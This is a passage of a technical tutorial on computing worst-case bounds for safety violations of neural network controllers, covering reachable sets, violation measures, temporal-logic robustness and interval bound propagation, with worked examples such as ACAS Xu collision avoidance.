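# Worst-case bounds on safety violations of neural network controllers, computed with intervals and flowpipes

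## Learned controllers, reachable sets and the need for a worst-case bound

A controller is a rule that chooses an action based on a system's current state, such as how hard to brake or how much current to feed a motor. Engineers traditionally derived these rules by hand from equations. Many now train a neural network instead, either by reinforcement learning, in which the network learns by trial and error to increase a reward, or by having it imitate a slower controller that already works. The trained network often performs very well, but training doesn't guarantee safety, and nobody can find rare failures by reading the network's weights.

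Reachability analysis is one way to get a guarantee about a controlled system. It computes a set that contains every state the system could reach from any allowed starting state, whereas a single run covers only one start. If all of those states are safe, every run is safe. If some are unsafe, an engineer can still calculate how badly the worst one breaks the safety rule, and no real run can break it by more.

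### The closed-loop system

A controller and the system it steers form a closed-loop system. The state determines the action, the action changes the state, and the new state determines the next action. When the controller is a neural network, researchers call the closed-loop system a neural feedback loop, a neural network control system or a neural feedback system; *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes all three names.

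In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) work through a good example, aircraft collision avoidance, in detail. ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, originally looked up its advice in tables of over 2 gigabytes, too large for older avionics. A proposed replacement uses 45 small networks that take up about 3 megabytes. Once a second, the controller receives the position and heading of an approaching aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and picks one of five turn rates between 3 degrees per second left and 3 degrees per second right. A collision is defined as the other aircraft coming within 500 feet. Clavière and colleagues ask whether the controller prevents this for every aircraft that enters a sensor range of 8,000 feet.

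In most models of this kind, the network reads the state x at fixed intervals and computes an action a = π(x), where π is the controller. The system holds that action constant until the next reading, which is called a zero-order hold. Between readings, the state follows the differential equation ẋ = f(x, a), where f is the dynamics, the rule for how the state changes under a given action. Clavière and colleagues also allow for computing time, so the command computed in one period takes effect in the next.

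Other models drop continuous time and jump from one reading to the next. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write the next state x⁺ as

x⁺ = x + δ·(F(x) + Bπ(x) + ε),

where δ is the time step, F(x) is how the state would drift without control, the matrix B converts the action into motion, and ε is a disturbance of limited size.

The dynamics f can be a textbook equation from physics or a network trained on data. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) handles both, and its experiments go up to 72 dimensions. Networks are a natural choice where no good equation exists, since they can approximate a broad range of practical systems, as *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) argues. The closed loop then contains two networks, the controller and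 the dynamics model, and each takes the other's output as input.

### Why simulation cannot establish safety

Simulating the system from many starting states is a good way to find failures, but it cannot show that there are none, because the allowed starting states usually form a continuum and any test samples only finitely many of them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) make this point about random sampling in *POLAR-Express*. Falsification, the deliberate search for a run that breaks the rule, has the same limit. Clavière and colleagues observe that it can prove a system unsafe but never safe.

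Simulation can also miss failures that happen between time steps. Reinforcement learning typically records the state only at the control steps, and Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, list the states in between as a separate reason why a controller that looked fine in training later fails verification. In the ACAS Xu example, Clavière and colleagues give the two aircraft speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second, so head-on they close at 1,300 feet per second. The collision circle is 1,000 feet across, and the intruder can cross it in under 0.8 seconds. A simulator that checks their positions once a second could find the aircraft 600 feet apart before they pass and 700 feet apart afterward, and record no collision. Clavière and colleagues criticize an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu for evaluating the reachable states only at separate instants.

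Verifying the network by itself is also not enough. Some tools prove facts about a network's output for a whole region of inputs, but Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, point out that these facts do not carry over directly to the closed loop, where the physics matters as much as the network. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, give the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast to stop. The car's present state is safe because it has not hit anything, but no available action will prevent the crash, since the mistake happened several steps earlier. Small errors can also add up. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, warn that a controller can be robust at every step and still break a safety rule over a long run.

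### Reachable sets, and why nobody computes them exactly

The reachable set at a given time contains all the states that the closed-loop system can be in at that time, from any allowed starting state. The reachable set over a time interval is the union of the reachable sets at every instant in the interval. A safety rule is a predicate that each state either meets or breaks, and the states that break it form the unsafe set. The system is safe exactly when the reachable set and the unsafe set have no state in common.

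That would settle the matter, but in general nobody can compute the reachable set. Clavière and colleagues note that the safety question is undecidable for nonlinear dynamics, whatever the controller, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

Even with very simple physics, the question whether a neural network control loop ever reaches a given target can be undecidable. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) showed this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, using a system whose next state is simply the network's output. The network has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and the system has only one starting state.

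Schilling and Zimmermann's proof makes the loop simulate a two-counter machine, a minimal computer with a program, a marker for the current line, and two counters that hold whole numbers. Its instructions can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. They store the line number and the two counters as the three state variables, and choose the weights so that one pass through the network carries out one instruction. Starting from (0, 0, 0), the loop reaches a state with the line number of the STOP instruction if and only if the program stops. A general method for deciding reachability would therefore also decide whether every two-counter program stops, which no algorithm can do.

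This proof needs an unlimited number of steps, but real analyses usually fix a horizon, which helps in some cases. Many networks are built from the function relu(z) = max(0, z), which is linear on each side of zero, so a layer of such units turns a polytope (a region with flat sides) into a finite collection of polytopes. In *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018) compute the output of each layer exactly in this way. Each unit is either on or off, so their procedure goes through up to 2ⁿ patterns for every polytope that enters a layer of n units. The ACAS Xu networks have 50 units in each hidden layer, which allows up to 2⁵⁰ patterns per polytope, or more than 10¹⁵.

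So practical methods compute a larger set that contains the exact reachable set. An enclosure is a set guaranteed to contain every value a function takes on a given set of inputs. An abstract state is a finite description of a set that contains all the reachable states at a step, and a concrete state is a single actual state in that set. The simplest abstract state is a box, which uses one interval for each state variable and so describes infinitely many concrete states with a few numbers. In one of the boxes that Clavière and colleagues use, the intruder is 8,000 to 8,500 feet ahead and up to 20 feet to one side, with a relative heading between 3.10 and 3.14 radians.

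A method is sound if its enclosures contain every trajectory that the true system could take, and a bound is sound if it is never smaller than the true worst case. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since the set of all conceivable states is a sound enclosure, but that set is useless for proving safety. The difficulty is keeping the enclosures tight, meaning close to the true set, without excessive computation.

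### The basic loop

Most methods run forward in time from the starting states. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) attributes the dominance of this direction to the poor scaling of methods that work backward from the target or unsafe states. Wang and colleagues set out the scheme that the forward methods share. It begins with an abstract state that contains all the allowed starts, and each control period then goes as follows:

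1. Enclose the actions: find a set that contains the network's output for every state in the current abstract state.
2. Enclose the next states: find a set that contains everywhere the system can go before the next reading, under any of those actions. In continuous time the sequence of such sets is a flowpipe.
3. Compare this set with the unsafe set.
4. Take an enclosure of the states at the end of the period as the new abstract state, and repeat until the horizon.

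Soundness follows by induction. If the abstract state contains the true state at one reading, then the enclosure of the actions contains the true action, and the enclosure of the motion contains the true motion, including its endpoint, so the next abstract state contains the next true state. Clavière and colleagues prove their procedure sound along these lines. For each one-second period, they keep a wide box for the whole period and a tighter one for its last instant, and carry only the tighter one forward. Since their controller has only five possible commands, they also keep a separate box for each command, which preserves the link between where the aircraft is and how it is turning.

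If no enclosure touches the unsafe set, the system is safe up to the horizon. Xiang and Johnson (2018) prove this as a lemma in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*. The true reachable set lies inside the enclosure, so it cannot touch the unsafe set either. The guarantee extends to all time if the new abstract states at some step all lie inside those of the step before, because the system can then reach nothing new. Kresse and colleagues stop the computation when this happens.

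If an enclosure touches the unsafe set, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain real states or consist entirely of slack that the method added. Wang and Zhu give an example of this using an oscillator with two state variables, whose controller is a short program with two linear rules. The controller has 120 steps of 0.05 seconds to bring the oscillator to a target region. It succeeded in extensive simulations, but the region computed by the reachability tool Flow* kept expanding, and the tool could not determine whether the oscillator always reaches the target. An inconclusive result also gives little help to someone who wants to improve the controller, which is a good reason to measure the size of the violation as well.

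### From interval analysis to networks in the loop

The oldest technique behind these bounds is interval analysis, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) describes it as a classical field. Numerical analysts used it to bound rounding errors in computer arithmetic, control theorists used it to enclose the behaviour of dynamical systems, and machine-learning researchers later used it to bound the outputs of networks. For some time, the tools for differential equations and the tools for networks developed largely separately.

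Early methods for bounding the reachable sets of systems with neural network controllers appeared around 2018. In February of that year, Xiang and colleagues published a polytope method for ReLU networks that control piecewise linear systems. In May, Xiang and Johnson extended the idea to networks with other activation functions by dividing the input set into small boxes and bounding the output on each. In November, Ivanov and colleagues used the fact that the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function, solves a simple differential equation. They rewrote the whole network as a system of differential equations and analysed it together with the physical system using existing tools such as Flow*. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) describes another early approach, which encodes the controller and dynamics as one large optimisation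 problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Akinwande and colleagues divide current methods into those that propagate sets step by step and those that solve a combinatorial problem over several steps at once. They judge that the first kind loses too much precision and the second does not scale to large networks, so neither can yet handle the networks and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.

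### A running example

A system with one state variable is enough to show where the precision goes. Its dynamics and controller are

x⁺ = x + ½π(x), with π(x) = relu(−x) − relu(x).

The controller is a small network with two hidden units. One takes −x as input and the other takes x, and the network outputs the first unit's value minus the second's. The starting state can be anywhere in the box [−1, 1]. The safety rule requires x to be at most 0.6 after one step, but it doesn't restrict the starting state, so a start at x = 1 is allowed.

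The true answer takes two lines of algebra. If x is zero or positive, relu(−x) = 0 and relu(x) = x, so π(x) = −x. If x is negative, relu(−x) = −x and relu(x) = 0, so again π(x) = −x. The controller always pushes against the state with equal strength, and the next state is

x⁺ = x − ½x = ½x.

As x ranges over [−1, 1], the next state ranges over exactly [−0.5, 0.5]. Its largest value is 0.5, so the rule holds with a margin of 0.1.

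A network with thousands of units cannot be simplified this way, so a verification method has to analyze the units as they are. Any sound method must return an upper bound of at least 0.5 here. A bound between 0.5 and 0.6 proves the rule, but a bound above 0.6 does not, even though the controller is safe.

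## How a broken safety rule becomes a number, for one state and for a whole set

The violation of a safety rule is a number that is zero for a state that meets the rule and grows as the state breaks the rule further. A verifier that checks only whether a system meets the rule x ≤ 0.6 can answer only "yes", "no" or "unknown". Those answers don't distinguish a system that might reach 0.61, which needs a small correction, from one that might reach 5, which probably needs a different controller.

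### The violation of a single state

Wang and Zhu define such a number for VEL, the tool with which they train controllers against a verifier. Their predicates start from linear inequalities A·x ≤ b, where x is the vector of state variables, A is a vector of coefficients and b is a constant. "And" and "or" join these into larger predicates. Three rules then give the violation L of a state s:

- L(s, A·x ≤ b) = max(A·s − b, 0)
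- L(s, φ₁ and φ₂) = max(L(s, φ₁), L(s, φ₂))
- L(s, φ₁ or φ₂) = min(L(s, φ₁), L(s, φ₂))

In the running example, A = 1 and b = 0.6, so the state x = 1 has a violation of 0.4 and the state x = 0.5 has a violation of zero.

The violation is zero exactly when the state meets the predicate. For a single inequality, this holds because A·s − b is positive only if A·s exceeds b. Violations are never negative, so when two predicates are joined by "and", the larger of their violations is zero only if both are. When they are joined by "or", the smaller is used, and it is zero if either violation is.

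The language has no "not", but it can still describe obstacles. The oscillator from the previous section must stay out of a small rectangle, where x₁ lies between −0.3 and −0.25 and x₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.35. Wang and Zhu write the safe states as

x₁ ≤ −0.3 or x₁ ≥ −0.25 or x₂ ≤ 0.2 or x₂ ≥ 0.35.

A state inside the rectangle breaks all four inequalities, and its four violations are its distances to the four walls. L is the smallest of these, the distance to the nearest wall. The rectangle is 0.05 wide in x₁, so L cannot exceed 0.025 for any state inside it. States on the walls count as safe. Wang and Zhu later used the same predicates in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* to keep a system safe while it is still learning.

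### The size depends on how one writes the rule

The inequalities x ≤ 0.6 and 10x ≤ 6 allow the same states, but at x = 1 the first gives a violation of 0.4 and the second gives 4. Zero means the same thing however the rule is written, while any other value can be interpreted only by knowing which form of the rule was used.

One remedy is to divide each inequality by the length of A, the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. A·s − b is then the ordinary distance from s to the boundary, with its sign showing which side s is on. Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) note this in *pacSTL* for linear rules of this kind. Both versions of the example now give 0.4.

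Dividing by the length of A isn't always an improvement. In one of Wang and Zhu's benchmarks, an adaptive cruise control must satisfy −x₁ + 1.4x₂ + x₄ + 10 ≤ 0. Here x₁ and x₄ are the positions of two cars and x₂ is a speed, so the rule requires a gap of at least 10 plus 1.4 times the speed. As written, the violation is the amount by which the gap is too short. Dividing it by the length of A, about 1.99, gives a distance in a space that mixes positions with speeds, which has no clear physical meaning.

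Scaling matters most when a predicate joins inequalities about different quantities, because "and" and "or" compare their violations directly. Wang and Zhu's cart-pole benchmark requires one variable to stay within ±2.4 and another within ±0.21. A violation of 0.1 is 4% of the first limit and nearly half of the second, but L assigns both the same value. If the number will guide a decision, it makes sense to divide each inequality by a tolerance first, so that a violation of 1 is about equally serious for every inequality.

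### Other ways to measure a violation

Signal temporal logic is a language for rules about how a signal behaves over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It comes with its own number, the robustness, which is positive when a signal meets the rule and negative when it doesn't. For x ≤ 0.6 the robustness is 0.6 − x. "And" takes the minimum, "or" takes the maximum, and "not" flips the sign. For predicates without "not", the violation is the robustness with its sign reversed and its negative values cut off:

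L(s, φ) = max(−ρ(s, φ), 0),

where ρ is the robustness. This holds for any such combination because reversing the sign turns every minimum into a maximum and vice versa, and the cut-off preserves the order.

The cut-off discards the safety margin. The states x = 0.59 and x = 0.1 both have a violation of zero, but their robustness is 0.01 and 0.5, respectively. The robustness is therefore more useful for judging how much wear or sensor error a safe controller could tolerate. The violation suits a search for a controller that only has to satisfy the rule, since it gives no reward for being safer than the rule requires.

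Other measures apply only to whole sets. *Failing with Grace* (Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos, 2021) uses the size of the overlap between the reachable set's enclosure and the unsafe set. *Verification in the Loop* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the negative of that size when the two sets overlap, and the squared distance between them when they don't touch.

Overlap measures how much of the set is unsafe, which can be very different from how far the worst state exceeds the limit. Suppose we add a second variable y to the running example and keep the rule x ≤ 0.6. A box with x in [0, 1.6] and y in [0, 0.01] overlaps the unsafe set in a strip of area 1 × 0.01 = 0.01. A box with x in [0, 0.61] and y in [0, 1] also has an overlap of 0.01. But the worst violation is 1 in the first box and only 0.01 in the second.

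*Verification in the Loop* also tries the Wasserstein distance, which treats two sets as piles of sand and measures how much sand must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. The paper uses it to compare the reachable set at the last step with the goal and with the unsafe set. The distance is convex, which helps an optimizer, but it averages over the whole set, so a small corner that extends far into the unsafe region hardly changes it.

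Shen and Chou penalize the size of the reachable set during training. The penalty doesn't depend on the unsafe set. A small set is easier to steer around obstacles and usually easier to verify, but even a very small set can lie entirely inside an obstacle.

Another approach is to replace the number with a ranking of outcomes, as Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025) do for the outputs of a single network in *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*. In their example, a robot reads road signs from slightly altered images. The computed score is between 1 and 3 for "stop" and between 2 and 4 for "yield", so the verifier can't determine which sign the network will choose. A conventional check would fail or return "unknown". But both signs belong to a group the analyst has labelled safety-critical, and the verifier can prove that the network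 never mistakes the sign for an ordinary one such as a speed limit. They call this result "abstract safe".

Such levels add information that L lacks, because a state 0.1 past a comfort limit and a state 0.1 inside a wall have the same violation. But the analyst has to supply the levels, and Marzari and colleagues accept that they depend on judgment. The levels also describe a single network decision, while L describes the physical state that results from many decisions.

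### From one state to a box

The worst violation of an abstract state S is the largest violation of any concrete state in it:

W(S, φ) = max of L(s, φ) over all s in S.

For a single inequality and a box, a short formula gives this maximum exactly. Describe the box by its centre c and its radius r, where rᵢ is half the width of the box in variable i. Every state in the box is then c + e for some offset e whose entries satisfy |eᵢ| ≤ rᵢ, and

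A·(c + e) = A·c + A₁e₁ + A₂e₂ + … + Aₙeₙ.

The variables of a box can vary independently, so each term can take its largest value at the same time as the others. The largest value of Aᵢeᵢ is |Aᵢ|rᵢ, which it takes at the upper end if Aᵢ is positive and at the lower end if Aᵢ is negative. So the largest value of A·x over the box is A·c + |A|·r, where |A| contains the absolute values of the coefficients, and

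W(S, A·x ≤ b) = max(A·c + |A|·r − b, 0).

In the cruise-control benchmark, x₁ starts between 90 and 110, x₂ between 32 and 32.05, and x₄ between 10 and 11. The centre contributes −100 + 1.4 × 32.025 + 10.5 = −44.665, and the radius contributes 10 + 0.035 + 0.5 = 10.535. Adding these and subtracting b = −10 gives −24.13 inside the maximum, so the worst violation is zero. Even the worst starting state has a gap 24.13 longer than the rule requires. The work grows in proportion to the number of state variables, so this step is negligible next to computing the box.

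The formula is exact for the box, but the box may contain states that the system can't reach. Suppose the reachable states are the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the rule is x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.2. Every point on the diagonal has x₁ − x₂ = 0, so the true violation is zero. The smallest box around the diagonal is the whole unit square, which contains (1, 0), so the formula returns 0.8. Wang and Zhu accept some of this overestimation. Their tool computes curved sets called Taylor models, then measures the violation on a box around each one.

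"And" adds no slack, since the largest violation of either part over the box is just the larger of the two separate maxima.

### From a box to a whole run

A verifier produces a sequence of abstract states S₁, S₂, …, S_T. Wang and Zhu specify that the system must always satisfy a safety predicate and must end in a goal region. They take the largest safety violation over all steps and the goal violation at the last step only. The violation of the run is the larger of the two. In the oscillator example, the enclosure never touches the obstacle, so the violation of the run is the amount by which its last box extends beyond the target.

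The formula starts at S₁, which includes the starting states because in VEL, Sᵢ covers the whole control period from step i − 1 to step i. S_T likewise covers the whole last period, so the system must be in the goal region throughout it.

Taking the maximum over time does not loosen the bound, but it ignores how long a violation lasts. A run that enters an obstacle for an instant can have the same violation as one that stays at the same depth for a minute.

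"Reach the goal at some time" would be harder to measure than "be in the goal at the end". For a single run, the measure would be the smallest goal violation over all steps. But different starting states may reach the goal at different steps, so there may be no single step at which the whole abstract state is inside it. Using the final step avoids this problem, although a controller that reaches the goal and then leaves it fails the test.

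### Why "or" makes the bound loose

For "or", Wang and Zhu apply the same recursion to a set as to a single state. They compute the worst violation of each part over the whole box and take the smaller result, R. They present R as a restatement of the maximum W, but the two can differ.

R is never too small. Take any state s in the box. Its violation of "φ₁ or φ₂" is the smaller of L(s, φ₁) and L(s, φ₂), so it is no larger than either of them. L(s, φ₁) is at most the worst violation of φ₁ over the box, and L(s, φ₂) is at most the worst violation of φ₂. The violation of s is therefore at most the smaller of these two worst cases, which is R. This holds for every s in the box, and so

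max over s of min(L(s, φ₁), L(s, φ₂)) ≤ min(max over s of L(s, φ₁), max over s of L(s, φ₂)).

The left side is W and the right side is R. The argument also holds for nested predicates, because overestimating the inputs to a maximum or minimum never underestimates its output.

The gap between the two sides can be large. Suppose x can be anywhere in [0, 1] and the obstacle is the interval (0.4, 0.6), so the safe states satisfy x ≤ 0.4 or x ≥ 0.6. The true worst violation is 0.1, at the middle of the obstacle, x = 0.5. The recursion instead maximizes the violation of each inequality separately. It gets 0.6 for both, at x = 1 for x ≤ 0.4 and at x = 0 for x ≥ 0.6. The minimum of the two is therefore 0.6, six times the true value.

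The recursion has combined the worst cases of two different states, x = 0 and x = 1. Neither state is near the obstacle, and no single state has both worst cases. A larger box increases the overestimate. For x in [−10, 10], the recursion returns 9.6, while the true worst violation is still 0.1.

The error is easy to avoid for one box-shaped obstacle. In each variable, the deepest point of the state's interval is the one closest to the middle of the obstacle. Its depth is the distance to the nearer wall, counted as negative if the point lies outside the two walls. The result is the smallest depth over all variables, or zero if that is negative. It is exact because the variables of a box are independent, so one state can take the deepest value in all of them at once. In the example, the chosen point is 0.5 and the result is 0.1. Cutting the box at 0.5 also works here, because the recursion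 returns exactly 0.1 for each half.

Even without these corrections, for a box and one box-shaped obstacle, R is zero exactly when the box contains no unsafe state. If the box and the obstacle have no state in common, their intervals must fail to overlap in at least one variable, because otherwise a shared value from each variable would together form a shared state. In the variable without an overlap, the whole box lies on one side of the obstacle, so every state in the box satisfies the same inequality. The worst violation of that inequality is zero, so the minimum is zero too. Conversely, R is at least W, so it can't be zero if the box contains an unsafe state. The result also holds for several box-shaped obstacles, because "and" joins the separate tests and adds no slack.

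The zero test can fail for other shapes. Let the unsafe set be the triangle where x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ < 1, and consider the box with x₁ in [−1, 0.5] and x₂ in [1, 2]. The box lies entirely outside the triangle, because x₂ is at least 1 throughout the box, so any positive x₁ makes the sum larger than 1. But some states in the box are safe only because x₁ ≤ 0, and others only because x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. No single inequality shows that the whole box is safe, so the recursion returns 0.5 instead of 0.

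Overlapping safe regions cause the same error. Every number satisfies "x ≤ 0.6 or x ≥ 0.4", yet for x in [0, 1] the recursion computes a violation of 0.4. A robot allowed in either of two adjoining rooms could trigger this false alarm whenever the box bounding its possible positions extends through the doorway.

### Temporal-logic robustness over reachable sets

To handle sets of signals in temporal logic, Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions*, replace the single robustness value with an interval. Each inequality gets a lower and an upper bound, and "and", "or" and the time operators combine the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately. They prove that the resulting interval contains the robustness of every signal inside the given bounds. If the whole interval is at or above zero, every signal meets the rule, and if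 it is entirely below zero, every signal breaks it. Otherwise the result is undefined.

For the obstacle (0.4, 0.6) and x in [0, 1], the robustness of each inequality ranges from −0.6 to 0.4, so "or" gives [−0.6, 0.4]. The true range is [−0.1, 0.4]. The upper end is exact, but the lower end is too low by 0.5, the same error as in the bound on the violation.

Baird and colleagues say their interval isn't the smallest possible in general, but they identify a class of rules for which it is. These rules contain no "not", and increasing any state variable never lowers the robustness of any of their inequalities. All the inequalities then have their worst case at the same corner of the box, so the combined worst case occurs at an actual state. The obstacle rule doesn't qualify, because increasing x raises the robustness of x ≥ 0.6 but lowers that of x ≤ 0.4.

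*Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic* (Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto, 2025) uses the truth values true, false and undetermined. "True or undetermined" is true, while "undetermined or undetermined" stays undetermined, even if every state satisfies one side or the other. The method tracks which reachable sets caused an undetermined result and recomputes only those more finely. This takes less computation than refining the whole run, but the three truth values don't distinguish a slight failure from a severe one.

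Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, computed robustness intervals for controllers that act on camera images. No equation gives the image for a state, so they replaced the camera with a network trained to generate a 96-by-96-pixel image from the state. They propagated boxes through 20 control steps and bounded the robustness over the resulting boxes. Under one rule, a braking car's distance to a stopped vehicle must never fall below 0 and must be at most 3.5 at the end. The lower bound on the rule's robustness uses the smallest distance in each box and the largest distance in the last one, much like Wang and Zhu's violation for a run.

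In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the rule limits the pole's angle to 12 degrees. Geng and colleagues computed robustness intervals for ten starting boxes. The average width was 0.695 when they bounded the two networks with plain interval arithmetic and 0.010 when they used CROWN, which bounds a network with linear functions of its input. The dynamics, the rule and the starting boxes were the same, so nearly all of the wider interval came from the looseness of interval arithmetic's bounds on the networks. CROWN took about 53 seconds per box, compared with 0.07 seconds for interval arithmetic. These intervals hold for the loop with the generated images. Geng and colleagues tested but did not prove how well those images match the real camera's.

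### What zero proves and what a positive value can mean

A computed violation of zero means no enclosure touches the unsafe set, so the system is safe up to the horizon, provided the model is right. Wang and Zhu prove this in two theorems, one for a single abstract state and one for a run.

Their theorems cover only the zero case, but the inequalities above also apply when the result is above zero. No real run can have a violation larger than W, and W is at most R. A result of 0.05 therefore guarantees that the system never breaks the rule by more than 0.05. If the rule already includes a safety margin of 0.1, that guarantee may be enough for an engineer.

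A positive value may mean that a real run breaks the rule, either at a control step or only between two control steps. It may also come entirely from slack in the enclosure, in the box around it, or in the treatment of "or". The value alone doesn't show which cause applies, and the goal of VEL is to reduce it to zero in every case.

Geng and colleagues make a related distinction between two kinds of starting box that their method can't decide. A "mixed" box contains some starts that meet the rule and some that break it, so no method could give one verdict for the whole box. In a "loose" box, all the starts have the same outcome, but the enclosure is too wide to show it. They guess which kind a box is by fitting a statistical model to the robustness of 1,000 simulated runs. A wrong guess wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because every verdict still comes from the enclosure.

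### Bracketing the truth with simulation

If a simulated run from an allowed starting state has a violation of v, then the true worst violation is at least v. The enclosure gives an upper bound R, so the true worst violation lies between v and R.

Suppose the rule in the running example were x ≤ 0.4 instead of x ≤ 0.6, and some method enclosed the next state in [−0.8, 0.8]. The upper bound on the violation is then 0.4. A simulated run from x = 0.9 ends at 0.45, which violates the rule by 0.05, so the system is unsafe and the true worst violation is between 0.05 and 0.4. A run from x = 1 ends at 0.5 and raises the lower bound to 0.1. This is the true worst violation, so the remaining gap between the bounds is due to the loose enclosure. With the original rule, x ≤ 0.6, the same enclosure gives an upper bound of 0.2. No simulation can raise the lower bound above zero, because the next state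 never exceeds 0.5, so a tighter enclosure is needed to show that the system is safe.

A simulation that skips moments in time still gives a valid lower bound, but the bound may be weak. In the head-on aircraft encounter from the previous section, the once-a-second simulator could show no violation even though the intruder comes 500 feet too close. A strict proof must also account for the simulator's rounding and integration errors, for example by enclosing the single trajectory, which is much easier than enclosing a set of trajectories.

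Krasowski and colleagues compared robustness computed from reachable sets with robustness computed from simulated runs of a quadrotor. The quadrotor had to stay below 1.5 metres, rise above 0.85 metres within the first second and remain there, and keep either its linear or its angular velocity low. They obtained a robustness interval of [0.0350, 0.1305] from the reachable sets and [0.0631, 0.1195] directly from 1,500 simulated runs. Both intervals lie above zero, so the quadrotor meets the rule by both methods, but the worst-case margin from the sets is just over half the margin from the runs.

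These sets came from sampled data, so both results are statistical. With very high confidence, a new run falls outside the interval from the sets at most 9.1% of the time, and outside the interval from the runs at most 2.2% of the time. The interval from the sets is wider and contains the other, so the 2.2% limit applies to both, and the extra width adds no assurance. However, the sets can be reused. If the height limit changes, Krasowski and colleagues can evaluate the new rule on the same sets in about 0.4 seconds, while the direct method took 6.6 seconds, most of it spent generating runs. They add that the robustness interval would hold for every run if sound enclosures computed from a model replaced the sampled sets.

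## Passing a box through a neural network

In each control period, the verifier first computes a set that contains every action the network can output for states in the current box. It can propagate intervals through the network, or it can bound the network's output above and below by linear functions of the state. Linear bounds take more computation, but they preserve some of the action's dependence on the state.

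### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic has a rule for each basic operation:

- Sum: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- Difference: [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- Product: [a, b] · [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd
- Increasing function: g([a, b]) = [g(a), g(b)]

Each rule gives the exact range if the inputs vary independently. Checking the four corners is enough for the product rule because xy is linear in each variable when the other is fixed.

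Harapanahalli and colleagues use the term "inclusion function" for a sound interval version of a function, one whose result always contains the function's range on the box. Chaining inclusion functions gives another inclusion function, by the same step-by-step argument that makes the basic loop sound. So we can enclose a function's range if we can break the function into simple steps.

The enclosure may be too wide, because each rule ignores whether two intervals came from the same variable. For x in [0, 1], the difference rule puts x − x in [−1, 1], although x − x is always zero. This is called the dependency problem, and it makes the result depend on how the function is written. Harapanahalli and colleagues give the example of (x + 1)² on [−1, 1], which produces the exact range [0, 4] as written but [−1, 4] when expanded to x² + 2x + 1. Reaching −1 would require x² to be 0 and 2x to be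 −2 for the same x, which is impossible.

### Interval bound propagation

A network layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies an activation function such as relu to each entry. Interval bound propagation takes a box through these steps in order. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the box by its centre c and radius r, and compute the box after the linear step as

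c′ = Wc + b, r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This is the formula for the worst violation of a linear inequality over a box, applied to each row of W. The activation function then acts on both ends of each interval, which is enough because common activation functions never decrease. For relu, the interval [l, u] becomes [relu(l), relu(u)]. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

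Take a small network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = relu(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂ − 1.

Let x₁ range over [0, 2] and x₂ over [−1, 1], so that c = (1, 0) and r = (1, 1).

1. The rows of the first weight matrix are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both sums therefore have centre 1 and radius 2, which gives [−1, 3] for each.
2. Applying relu to the ends gives [0, 3] for both h₁ and h₂. Each now has centre 1.5 and radius 1.5.
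3. The output has centre 1.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 2 and radius 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, so the interval for y is [−1, 5].

The true range is [−1, 3]. When both hidden units are positive, x₂ cancels and h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 4. When only one is positive, the sum is at most 2. So y never exceeds 3.

The intervals for h₁ and h₂ are exact, and the error appears only when the last layer adds them. To reach y = 5, both units would have to equal 3 at once, but h₁ = 3 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 3 requires x₂ = −1. Interval bound propagation still includes y = 5 because it treats the units as independent. In a deeper network, the next layer would start from this oversized interval and could widen it further.

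Gowal and colleagues avoid some of this slack by merging the last linear layer with the property they want to check. Suppose the outputs are y₁ = h₁ + h₂ and y₂ = h₁, with h₁ and h₂ each in [0, 3], and the property depends on y₁ − y₂. The separate intervals for y₁ and y₂ are [0, 6] and [0, 3], and subtracting them gives [−3, 6]. Simplifying y₁ − y₂ to h₂ first gives [0, 3].

### Affine bounds

Affine bounds extend this idea to the whole network by using intervals only after the bounds are written in terms of the input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the best-known version. CROWN computes two linear functions of the input x that bound the network's output from below and above for every x in the box.

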